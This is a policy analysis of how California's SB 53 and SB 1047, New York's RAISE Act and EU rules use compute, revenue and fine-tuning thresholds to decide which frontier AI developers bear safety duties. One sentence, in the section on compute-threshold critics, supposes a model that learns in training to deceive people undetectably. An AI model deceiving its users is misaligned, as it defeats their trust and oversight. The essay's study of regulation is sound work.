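SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. The July 2025 text defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. An Assembly committee then added a requirement of $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. By September, the threshold had risen to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

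The $100 million revenue threshold mainly helped well-funded companies with few sales. It also protects the "smaller companies behind the frontier" that the law's findings mention, but the compute threshold already excluded most of them. By the calculation above, a single training run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay for one while earning less than $100 million a year has rich investors, and it is not behind the frontier by the law's own measure of compute.

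Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million in July to $500 million in the final version benefited companies that earn between those amounts. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, earned $104.8 million in 2025, while MiniMax earned $79 million, which is below both thresholds (Fortune, 2026). If Z.ai trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have just exceeded the July revenue threshold, but it is far below the final one.

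This looks more like a political compromise than a drafting fix. It exempted some companies from the main duties because opponents objected, and nothing suggests that their models are safer. The downside is limited because a developer that exceeds only the compute threshold still has the lighter duties. However, the public does not see that developer's safety framework.

Another amendment made between July and September may matter more. The July text applied to all of a large developer's foundation models and required the developer to explain how it excluded any it considered harmless. The final law covers only models that themselves exceed the compute threshold, so it leaves out the developer's smaller models, however capable they are.

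New York started with a different test before adopting the same $500 million threshold. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers counted as large if they had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The $5 million test mattered only for distilled models, because any other frontier model cost more than $100 million by definition.

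The March 2026 amendment removed the cost tests and the distillation clause, and adopted California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment narrowed the group of companies with the heavier duties. Future of Privacy Forum more cautiously says that the original test would have covered "a different (and potentially broader) set of companies".

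Two hypothetical companies show why the caution is justified. The first has spent $150 million training a frontier model and has no revenue. The original text would have given it the full duties, but the amended law gives it only the lighter ones. The second earns $600 million a year and has used cheap chips to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $80 million. The original text would not have covered it, but the amended law covers it fully.

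Whether the New York amendment improved the law depends on which of the law's recorded purposes one judges it by. It served Hochul's aim of a "unified benchmark" with California, because a company can now use one test for both states, and it fits her emphasis on "the biggest developers". The result is worse for the original sponsors, who wanted to limit critical harm. The amended text covers models that cost less to train, but it exempts well-funded companies with no sales, and developers of distilled models can fall outside it entirely.

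### Which models and companies the lines cover

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Only two models on Epoch's list had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

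In May 2025, Epoch forecast that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by 2026, about 30 (range 10 to 80) by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count each large training run once, so they exclude the many fine-tuned versions that companies release. They also exclude unannounced models.

Maldonado uses this forecast in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. The same threshold appears in the Illinois law and in a bipartisan draft bill in the US House, so any mistake in it would carry over to them. The forecast is a serious problem for a law that relies on compute alone. It is less serious for the state laws, because one company may train many of those models, and only companies above the revenue threshold have the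 heavier duties.

The choice between a $100 million and a $500 million revenue threshold made no difference to the leading American developers, whose revenue far exceeds both. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026, which is 210 times the $500 million threshold. Google and Meta also exceed it easily, because the laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

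The threshold matters more for Chinese developers and young start-ups. Z.ai's revenue grew by 132% in 2025 and MiniMax's by 159%. If each grew at the same rate again in 2026, they would earn about $243 million and $205 million, each still less than half the threshold. Yet in mid-July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, all came from Chinese companies, according to a second report in Fortune (2026). A developer's revenue can therefore be a poor guide to how widely people use its models, although popularity is not evidence of danger.

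### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem before answering. Such models perform better when they have more time to work on a problem, which uses more inference compute, the computing needed to answer a request. The same trained model may give a weak answer after a second but a strong one after an hour, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure that difference.

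OpenAI also released smaller versions, including o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini all used less than 10^25 training operations, so they probably fell below both the European and American thresholds. The July text of SB 53 would have required OpenAI to include models like these in its safety protocol or explain why it had left them out, but the final text removed that duty.

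*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a model that reasons at length or tries many times might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. Even if the true figure were 10^25, the model would only just reach the EU's threshold and would remain far below the American one. None of the compute-threshold rules the paper compares imposes any duty on inference.

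Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests counting inference compute too. But total inference compute mostly measures popularity. A small, harmless chatbot with a hundred million users could exceed any limit, while a dangerous model that one group ran for a week might not. Drafters could instead limit the compute used for each answer, but an operator can change that setting in a moment. A developer that has published its weights also cannot see what setting others choose.

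A better answer may be to bring back a performance test as a supplement to the compute threshold. Transformer's article defends SB 1047's early clause, calling it "a bit of a fudge" but arguing that a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one. The EU already has something similar, since the European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has capabilities equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

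### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball criticized compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He compared them with American banking rules, which are stricter for larger banks. Companies generally want to grow, so few will shrink to avoid a rule based on size. But compute is a cost that companies already want to cut, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example, Ball cited a Cohere model that came about a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

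Ball concluded that legislators face a bad choice over whether to keep raising the threshold. If they do, the law covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon build equally capable models with less compute. If they leave it fixed, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

Heim and Koessler reply that training more efficiently is different from dodging the rule. With any given method, a developer that cuts its compute gets a weaker and generally less dangerous model. Methods improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. Transformer's article adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold just above today's models would therefore cover the first models with a new dangerous ability, and regulators could raise it if tests found nothing dangerous.

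This reply works for the first dangerous model but not for the cheaper ones that follow it. Transformer's article explicitly leaves aside whether thresholds should eventually rise or fall. The question is urgent because Epoch found that downloadable models trail closed ones by only six or seven months in cyber capabilities. If a frontier developer discovers in January that its model can carry out a major cyberattack, a company below the threshold may be giving away a comparable model by August. The early warning would still give governments and software companies half a year to prepare, but the law would place no duties on the company releasing the later model.

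Kevin Frazier and Andrew Reddie object to compute thresholds for a different reason. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), they argue that harm depends on how people use a model and on whether its training data suits that use. To illustrate the effect of use, they compare a large pickup truck driven slowly and carefully with small cars that teenagers drive at 90 miles an hour. As an example of unsuitable training data, a small medical model trained on North American records may fail in a rural African clinic.

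They are right about that kind of harm, but frontier AI laws deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Legislators can write other laws for unreliable medical software. Regulating use also comes too late for some of the dangers that frontier laws address. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect it.

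The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as an initial filter, with capability tests and risk assessments deciding which precautions a developer must take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach the same conclusion for the Institute for Law & AI and add that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. A law can also set different thresholds for different kinds of training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order, later revoked by President Trump, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

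The main argument for keeping a filter is that without one, every new model would need dangerous-capability tests, which are slow and expensive. That burden would fall hardest on start-ups, which critics of compute thresholds often want to protect. The critics' better argument is that a filter needs a second test for models it misses.

By this standard, the state laws use compute reasonably well. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations must make disclosures and report incidents, and its own assessment then determines its safety measures. SB 1047 relied more heavily on compute. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed required a developer of a covered model to build in a shutdown capability before training unless it could first rule out hazardous capabilities. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone, but only if developers could drop them once tests showed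 they were unnecessary.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do.

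They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of which exceeds a compute threshold. A law that regulates the whole company can address all of these problems, and it would have covered o3-mini without anyone counting operations.

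The state laws mix the two approaches. A developer has to cross the compute threshold before its revenue matters, and most of its duties concern its frontier models. Changing the trigger alone would therefore not achieve what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Legislators would also have to extend the duties to the developer's other models and its security practices, as the July text of SB 53 partly did.

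Any threshold based on company size treats some nearly identical companies differently. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue has no duty to publish a safety framework, while one with $501 million does. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid that work, so deliberate avoidance is probably rare. A bigger problem is that the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company's duties lag behind its growth. A company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties throughout 2027. Such growth is plausible in this industry, where OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reference to planned spending would reduce the delay, though regulators would have to rely on a company's account of its own plans.

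A spending threshold would also cover start-ups with rich investors and no sales, which a revenue threshold misses. It would be less effective at covering developers that build strong models cheaply. MiniMax had an adjusted loss of about $250 million in 2025 on revenue of $79 million, so it spent very roughly $330 million in total and could not have spent $1 billion on research. A spending threshold low enough to include MiniMax would also cover many companies with no frontier model, unless the law also kept a compute or capability test.

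Compute, cost, revenue and R&D spending all measure resources, so a company that achieves a lot with few resources will tend to fall below all four thresholds, and combining them would not help much. Only a test of the model itself would reliably cover such a company, which is why the EU's power to designate capable models is useful even though capability is hard to measure. The July text of SB 53 was more cautious. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them, but it could not itself extend the law to them.

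## Assigning duties when one company modifies another's model

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish. Often, though, one company trains a general model and publishes its weights, and another fine-tunes them for its own product. Legislators then have to decide whether to add the two companies' compute together, and which company should test the finished model and be responsible for it.

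Neither company is well placed to carry out duties for a modified model. The original developer cannot control what others do with published weights and may never hear about it. The modifier has the finished model but may know little about the original training. The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared a leaked specification, according to which GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, someone can noticeably change a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it.

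### How SB 1047 drew the line

The first versions of SB 1047 had no workable way to distinguish a derivative from a new model. They treated any model built on another as a derivative, and excluded only models trained entirely independently. Before releasing a covered model, its developer had to consider whether someone could cause critical harm with it "or a derivative model based on it", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The companies making derivatives had almost no duties. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives the example of a company that starts with Meta's Llama 3 400B, where Meta remains responsible for safety.

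Opponents objected to this in incompatible ways. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to guard against whatever third parties did with their models, and that the bill's "special treatment" of derivatives would entrench the largest developers. A coalition of industry associations said instead that the bill covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The more serious problem was a loophole that let a company take an existing model, train it for ten times as long as the original developer had, and still call the result a derivative.

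The bill's 5 June 2024 version set the threshold at a quarter of the compute used to train the original model. A model fine-tuned with more than that no longer counted as a derivative, so the original developer was not responsible for a model that someone else had substantially retrained. Because modifiers needed to know how much compute the original had used to apply this test, the bill required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give them enough information to determine whether they had exceeded the threshold.

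That version still exempted derivatives from most of the bill's duties, and it did not require a derivative to belong to someone else. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for their covered models and the derivatives.

The committee also replaced the threshold of a quarter of the original model's compute with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, without explaining why. A fixed threshold lets modifiers check by counting their own operations, although they still need to know whether the original was a covered model. The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27, a quarter would be 2.5 × 10^26, while the fixed threshold is only 3% of the original compute. As models grew,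 responsibility would have passed to modifiers after they used less compute relative to the original.

The committee let a new state agency change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, because the staff doubted that the number was right. Open-source developers worried that the agency might lower the threshold until it covered small projects. Amendments in August added a second condition, which no agency could change, that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Calvin explained the change on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He added that modifiers would count only their own fine-tuning, because an open model might have undergone an unknown amount before its release.

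The $10 million condition would have exempted nobody at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed in the earlier cost example. The condition mainly limited what the agency could achieve by lowering the compute threshold. If the agency had set it below about 7 × 10^24 operations, the cost condition would have started to exempt companies.

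The August amendments also seem to have introduced a drafting error. The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applies the $10 million condition to derivatives as well as to covered models. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations yet cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless it had been combined with other software, which a separate clause covered. The drafters almost certainly wanted the original developer to remain responsible for cheap modifications, which are by far the most common kind. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the courts never had to resolve the problem.

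### Whose compute counts in California and New York

SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models. It instead says that a model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's amended law copies this wording.

Both laws are ambiguous when one company trains a model and another modifies it. On a cumulative reading, the modifier must add the original developer's compute to its own. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. That phrase could be read narrowly to count only the company's own compute.

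Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, shows that both readings have awkward results. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the cumulative reading, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Airbnb might be unable to tell whether it had, and California's regulators would have the same difficulty, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used.

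On the narrow reading, companies whose products depend on AI could avoid these duties. Curl's examples are Cursor, which makes a coding tool, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI. Each could fine-tune an open model and offer a model close to the frontier without using enough computing of its own to cross the threshold. If a frontier developer bought one of these companies, it would have duties for its own models above the threshold, but whether those duties extended to a coding model built on another company's weights would still depend on the reading.

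Commentators on the two laws disagree or leave the question open. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, takes the narrow view that companies customizing someone else's model have no obligations. A reader quoted the clause about the original training run in reply and asked why it would not count. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the compute as cumulative, which is true on either reading when one company does all the training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. This answers the question for companies that leave the weights unchanged, but not for those that retrain them.

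The narrow reading, which excludes another company's compute, seems stronger. If that compute counted, the words "the person has used" would add almost nothing, and courts generally try to give every phrase some effect. The clause about later modifications still has a purpose on the narrow reading, since it stops a developer from leaving out its own fine-tuning. The main argument against this reading is that "a preceding foundation model" would naturally include one that somebody else trained.

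SB 53's findings do not resolve the matter. They call for tracking the frontier, which favors covering a company that turns an open model into a frontier one. They also show concern for smaller companies, but Airbnb is large and is not trying to reach the frontier. On the cumulative reading, any company with sales above $500 million could acquire the full duties by lightly fine-tuning a large enough open model. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 such companies in America, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Few will acquire the duties this way while most open models remain below 10^26 operations, but that protection will weaken as open models grow.

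Curl proposes a compromise that would count cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The term would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This would fix the worst cases by sparing the retailers and banks. However, because cumulative compute would still count, an AI company with $600 million in revenue could become a large frontier developer through a trivial amount of fine-tuning.

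Curl also suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change itself, but the statute, as archived by AGORA, only lets the department recommend new definitions to the legislature. An earlier version gave the Attorney General power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without an amendment, the question will probably stay open until a court decides it.

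### Who must update a transparency report

California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". *More on SB 53* raises the question of who must have made the modification. If a stranger substantially alters an open model, the original developer might not know, or might know but be unable to get the information. The post argues that the developer could still face fines. It proposes adding one sentence saying that modifications by unaffiliated third parties do not create new reporting obligations for the original developer.

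The danger to original developers is probably smaller than the post suggests. The duty arises when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A company that published its model's weights does not deploy a new version when somebody else alters and releases them. This is less clear if the original developer hosts its customers' modified models, because it might then be making those versions available too.

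The proposed sentence would remove that doubt. But if the original developer has no duty to report on the modified model, and the modifier is not a frontier developer under the narrow reading, nobody has to publish anything about it. A better amendment would also specify when the modifier must report. California enacted its law without either sentence, and the New York State Senate's text of the 2026 amendment keeps the original phrase.

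### Europe's one-third rule

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

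The guidelines also cover a modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 operations, where 10^25 is the level at which EU law presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10^23. A company fine-tuning Qwen could therefore apply the test without Alibaba's help.

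Europe also divides responsibility differently from SB 1047, the California bill, under which all responsibility for a model passed to the modifier at a single point. Under a recital in the AI Act, a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification. For example, the modifier might add information about new training data to the existing documentation. This fits each company's duties to what it knows, but it works less well for dangers that come from combining the original model with the modification, such as when fine-tuning brings out an ability the original developer had trained the model not to use.

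A fixed fraction can also miss very large modifications. A company could use 3 × 10^26 operations to modify a model trained with 10^27 and stay below one third, even though that is three times California's compute threshold for a frontier model. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the modification was significant, but the company would have had little warning.

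### Distilled and purchased models in New York

New York's original RAISE Act tried to cover knowledge distillation, a kind of copying that does not involve the original model's weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined it as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million and the larger model was a frontier model.

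The clause was narrower than it seemed and would mainly have covered smaller models made by companies that were already large developers. A newcomer that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have needed to train 17 such models to reach the $100 million in total spending that made a company a large developer subject to the law. The clause also required the teacher to be a frontier model in its own right, so a model distilled from another distilled model was outside the definition.

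The clause was also too broad. Many developers train models partly on text written by other models, and the definition could have covered a model trained this way if its abilities ended up similar to those of the model that wrote the text. Proving similarity would have required the kind of comparison the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

Cooley notes that the amended law dropped the clause, and California never had one. Curl warns that a developer could now train a large teacher model and distill it into a smaller student model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law. Training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but it has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. If it keeps the teacher for internal use and sells only the student, it need not publish a report on either. A large frontier developer would still have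 to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any risk assessments it made of the teacher's internal use.

The 2026 amendment also removed a useful rule about ownership. Under the original text, a company that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the duties of a large developer. The new definition covers only a person who "has trained" a frontier model or begun to, so a company that buys one outright and leaves it unmodified may not qualify. New York's amended law requires large frontier developers to renew their disclosure statements when a model changes hands, but that duty does not help if the buyer is not a frontier developer.

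### Closing gaps with multipliers

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine ways to gain capability without crossing a compute threshold and propose adjustments to how compute is counted. They discuss President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, and treat SB 1047 as a possible model for later bills.

Pistillo and Villalobos's first example is a developer whose model is below the compute threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer instead continues training the old one on general data. The second run is also below the threshold, but the two runs together exceed it, and the executive order did not make clear whether the second run counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because they found that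 general performance rises by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, when fine-tuning reaches 14.4%.

This is better evidence than California's legislators gave for a quarter or for 3 × 10^25, but it concerns average performance. The paper also shows three model families for which fine-tuning used less than 10% of the training compute, and notes that fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks. One of them, Minerva, was fine-tuned on mathematical data. Catastrophic misuse may also depend on a narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, so a modification well below 15% could matter a great deal.

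For distillation and related methods that train a new model with an older one's help, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a compute saving of up to ten times. A distilled model that used 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as having used 2 × 10^26. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they suggest a saving of 20% to 76%. An expanded model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would count as having used between 6.3 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26. California's threshold lies inside that range, so a statute would have to pick one number. They acknowledge that their estimates come from other researchers' experiments, which were not designed to measure these savings.

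Legislators have adopted little of this. The executive order is no longer in force. California and New York count fine-tuning from the first operation, not only once it reaches 15%, but they don't specify whose original training to include. Neither state adjusts its count for distillation or expansion. Europe's one-third figure is more than twice the paper's 15%, and it is used to decide who the provider is, not how much compute a model has used.

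### Two cases under each rule

Two hypothetical companies show how much the choice of rule matters. In case A, a retailer with $10 billion in annual revenue uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $14,000 and adds less than 0.01% to the model's compute.

In case B, a coding company with more than $500 million in revenue uses 5 × 10^25 operations to modify an open model that took 8 × 10^25 to train. This costs about $69 million and adds 62.5% to the original compute. The original model was below California's threshold, but the combined total of 1.3 × 10^26 is above it. There is good reason for a law meant to track the frontier to cover the coding company, but little reason for it to cover the retailer.

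| Rule | Case A: retailer | Case B: coding company | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024: no compute line for derivatives | No duties | No duties | Misses B |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024: a quarter of original compute | No duties | Unclear: the model is not a derivative, but is above 10^26 only if the original training counts | May miss B |
| SB 1047, later versions: 3 × 10^25, then also $10 million | No duties | Probably no duties, because the original was not a covered model | Misses B |
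| Original RAISE Act | No duties | No duties, because the company spent less than $100 million | Misses B |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, cumulative reading | Full duties | Full duties | Overreaches in A |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, narrow reading | No duties | No duties | Misses B |
| Curl's compromise | No duties | Full duties, if AI development is a substantial part of its business | None |
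| EU guidelines: one third of original compute | No duties as a model provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk | None |
| Pistillo and Villalobos: 15% of original compute | Fine-tuning does not count | Fine-tuning counts, and the total exceeds 10^26 | None |

Case B fell outside the later versions of SB 1047 because their fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. If the original model had used slightly more than 10^26 operations, the same $69 million of work would have made the coding company responsible. The drafters had considered companies that modify a frontier model, but not companies that create one by modifying a smaller one.

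The three rules that handle both cases correctly can fail in others. Curl's compromise would cover an AI company that did the same $14,000 of fine-tuning as the retailer. Europe's fraction-based rule could miss a very large modification if the original model was also very large. The 15% proposal determines how much compute to count, but legislators would still have to specify which company has the duties.

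A drafter could combine the best parts by counting all the compute that went into a model, whoever supplied it, but treating a modifier as a developer only if its own share exceeded a third of the original or 3 × 10^25 operations, whichever was lower. The retailer would be far below both figures, while the coding company would exceed both. A company that put 3 × 10^26 operations into modifying a model trained with 10^27 would stay just below a third, but would count as a developer because it exceeded the fixed figure. Whether a modifier had the full duties would still depend on the revenue threshold.

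Even this rule would not cover a retailer whose $14,000 of fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, whether by accident or on purpose. Any compute threshold low enough to cover that retailer would also cover thousands of harmless businesses. A law can address cheap modifications only through the duties it gives the original developer, or through separate rules on what people do with the models.

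### The effect on developers of open models

Making the original developer responsible for low-cost modifications is hardest on companies that publish their weights. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data, test the result and cut off a customer, but a company that has published its weights can do none of this. If SB 1047 had required such a company to guarantee the safety of every modified copy, it could have been sure of complying only by not publishing the weights.

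The bill's supporters reduced this burden in stages. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. In August, according to Calvin, the supporters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and clarified that a developer would be liable only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without the developer's help, the developer would not be responsible. Before releasing a very capable open model, a company would still have had to consider how others might modify it.

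New York's original bill took a similar approach to harm that other people caused. It held a developer responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. It also required large developers to test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk, but the amended law dropped that explicit requirement. Catastrophic risk under the California and New York laws does include risk from releasing a model for others to modify, so an open developer's framework should address it, though the developer can largely decide how.

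For open developers, the unresolved question of whether compute is cumulative may now matter more than liability. If the compute used to train the original model counts toward the total of a company that fine-tunes it, a developer that discloses training an open model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is telling large companies that they could become frontier developers by fine-tuning it. Those companies would have a reason to think they were exempt if they used a competitor's model whose compute figure was secret. Developers would then have an incentive to disclose less, contrary to the law's aim of increasing transparency.

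The transparency reports required by California and New York do not have to state a model's training compute. Requiring that figure would help modifiers apply the law, much as the June 2024 version of SB 1047 tried to do. It would not help with models whose developers the law does not cover. The law would also need to set a minimum for the modifier's own compute, because otherwise more retailers would learn from the figure that they had become frontier developers.

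## Wording safety duties that developers can meet

A law that covers the right companies can still fail if the duties it gives them are impossible to carry out or too vague to follow. California legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, rewriting some duties more than once, while companies, investors and academics argued in public about what each version meant. Some of their fears about the bill were based on what the text said, but others came from misreading it.

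### Safety before training

The March 2024 version required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a weapon of mass destruction, do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or cause comparable harm. Senator Wiener argued that nobody could rule out such abilities in the next generation of models without testing.

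Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that a developer could test a model only by training it but could not start training before making the determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) rejected this reading in its April analysis. Developers had to decide only whether they could make the determination, and the committee's staff expected that most could not. Those developers could still train their models after adopting cybersecurity measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol.

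The staff read that clause correctly, but another clause partly supported the trade associations. It barred developers without a positive determination from training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before training, a developer would have had little evidence about whether that risk existed.

By June, the drafters had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) still found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. Its staff proposed removing the exemption, and Wiener agreed to this at the hearing, according to a transcript from CalMatters.

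Removing the exemption ended the argument about proving safety in advance but made the bill more overinclusive. The exemption had let developers of large but harmless models avoid the bill's later duties. Without it, every covered model needed a safety protocol, a risk assessment and an annual certification, whatever it could do. The committee accepted this because the bill was written on the assumption that all models of that size were risky.

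The phrase "reasonable assurance" remained in the rules for the safety protocol. As Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out, the bill stated at the time that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The text therefore did not support opponents' claim that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe.

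A better objection was that the protocol had to specify its tests before training began. In a letter to legislators on 23 July, the AI developer Anthropic (2024) explained that training can last several months and that companies were still learning which tests to run. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and its staff had found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A law that fixed the tests in advance could commit the industry to poor ones.

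In August, the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which requires people to act as a reasonable person would in the same situation. They also let developers record specific tests before release instead of before training. Brookings expected the new standard to be less rigorous on safety and to provide more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. However, courts would have had few established AI safety practices to compare a developer's conduct with. A critic quoted in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* asked who would evaluate reasonable care and skeptically suggested a government board. In practice, judges and juries would have decided most disputes, and auditors would have had to assess reasonable care each year.

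Two less noticed changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee's staff consulted a dictionary, concluded that this arguably required developers only to try their best, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) then pointed out that the July text restricted only commercial and public use, which left its effect on in-house use unclear. The final text, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), included in-house use by covering any use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. This wording also addressed Anthropic's concern that the bill might have kept outside experts from testing a model until the developer had tested it.

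### Certification under penalty of perjury

In the March version, a developer had to certify a positive safety determination under penalty of perjury. By June, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign an annual certification, also under penalty of perjury, describing the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

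That claim was wrong, because perjury in California means willfully stating as true something you know is false. Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove. On this account, the threat of perjury mainly emphasizes that people must tell the truth.

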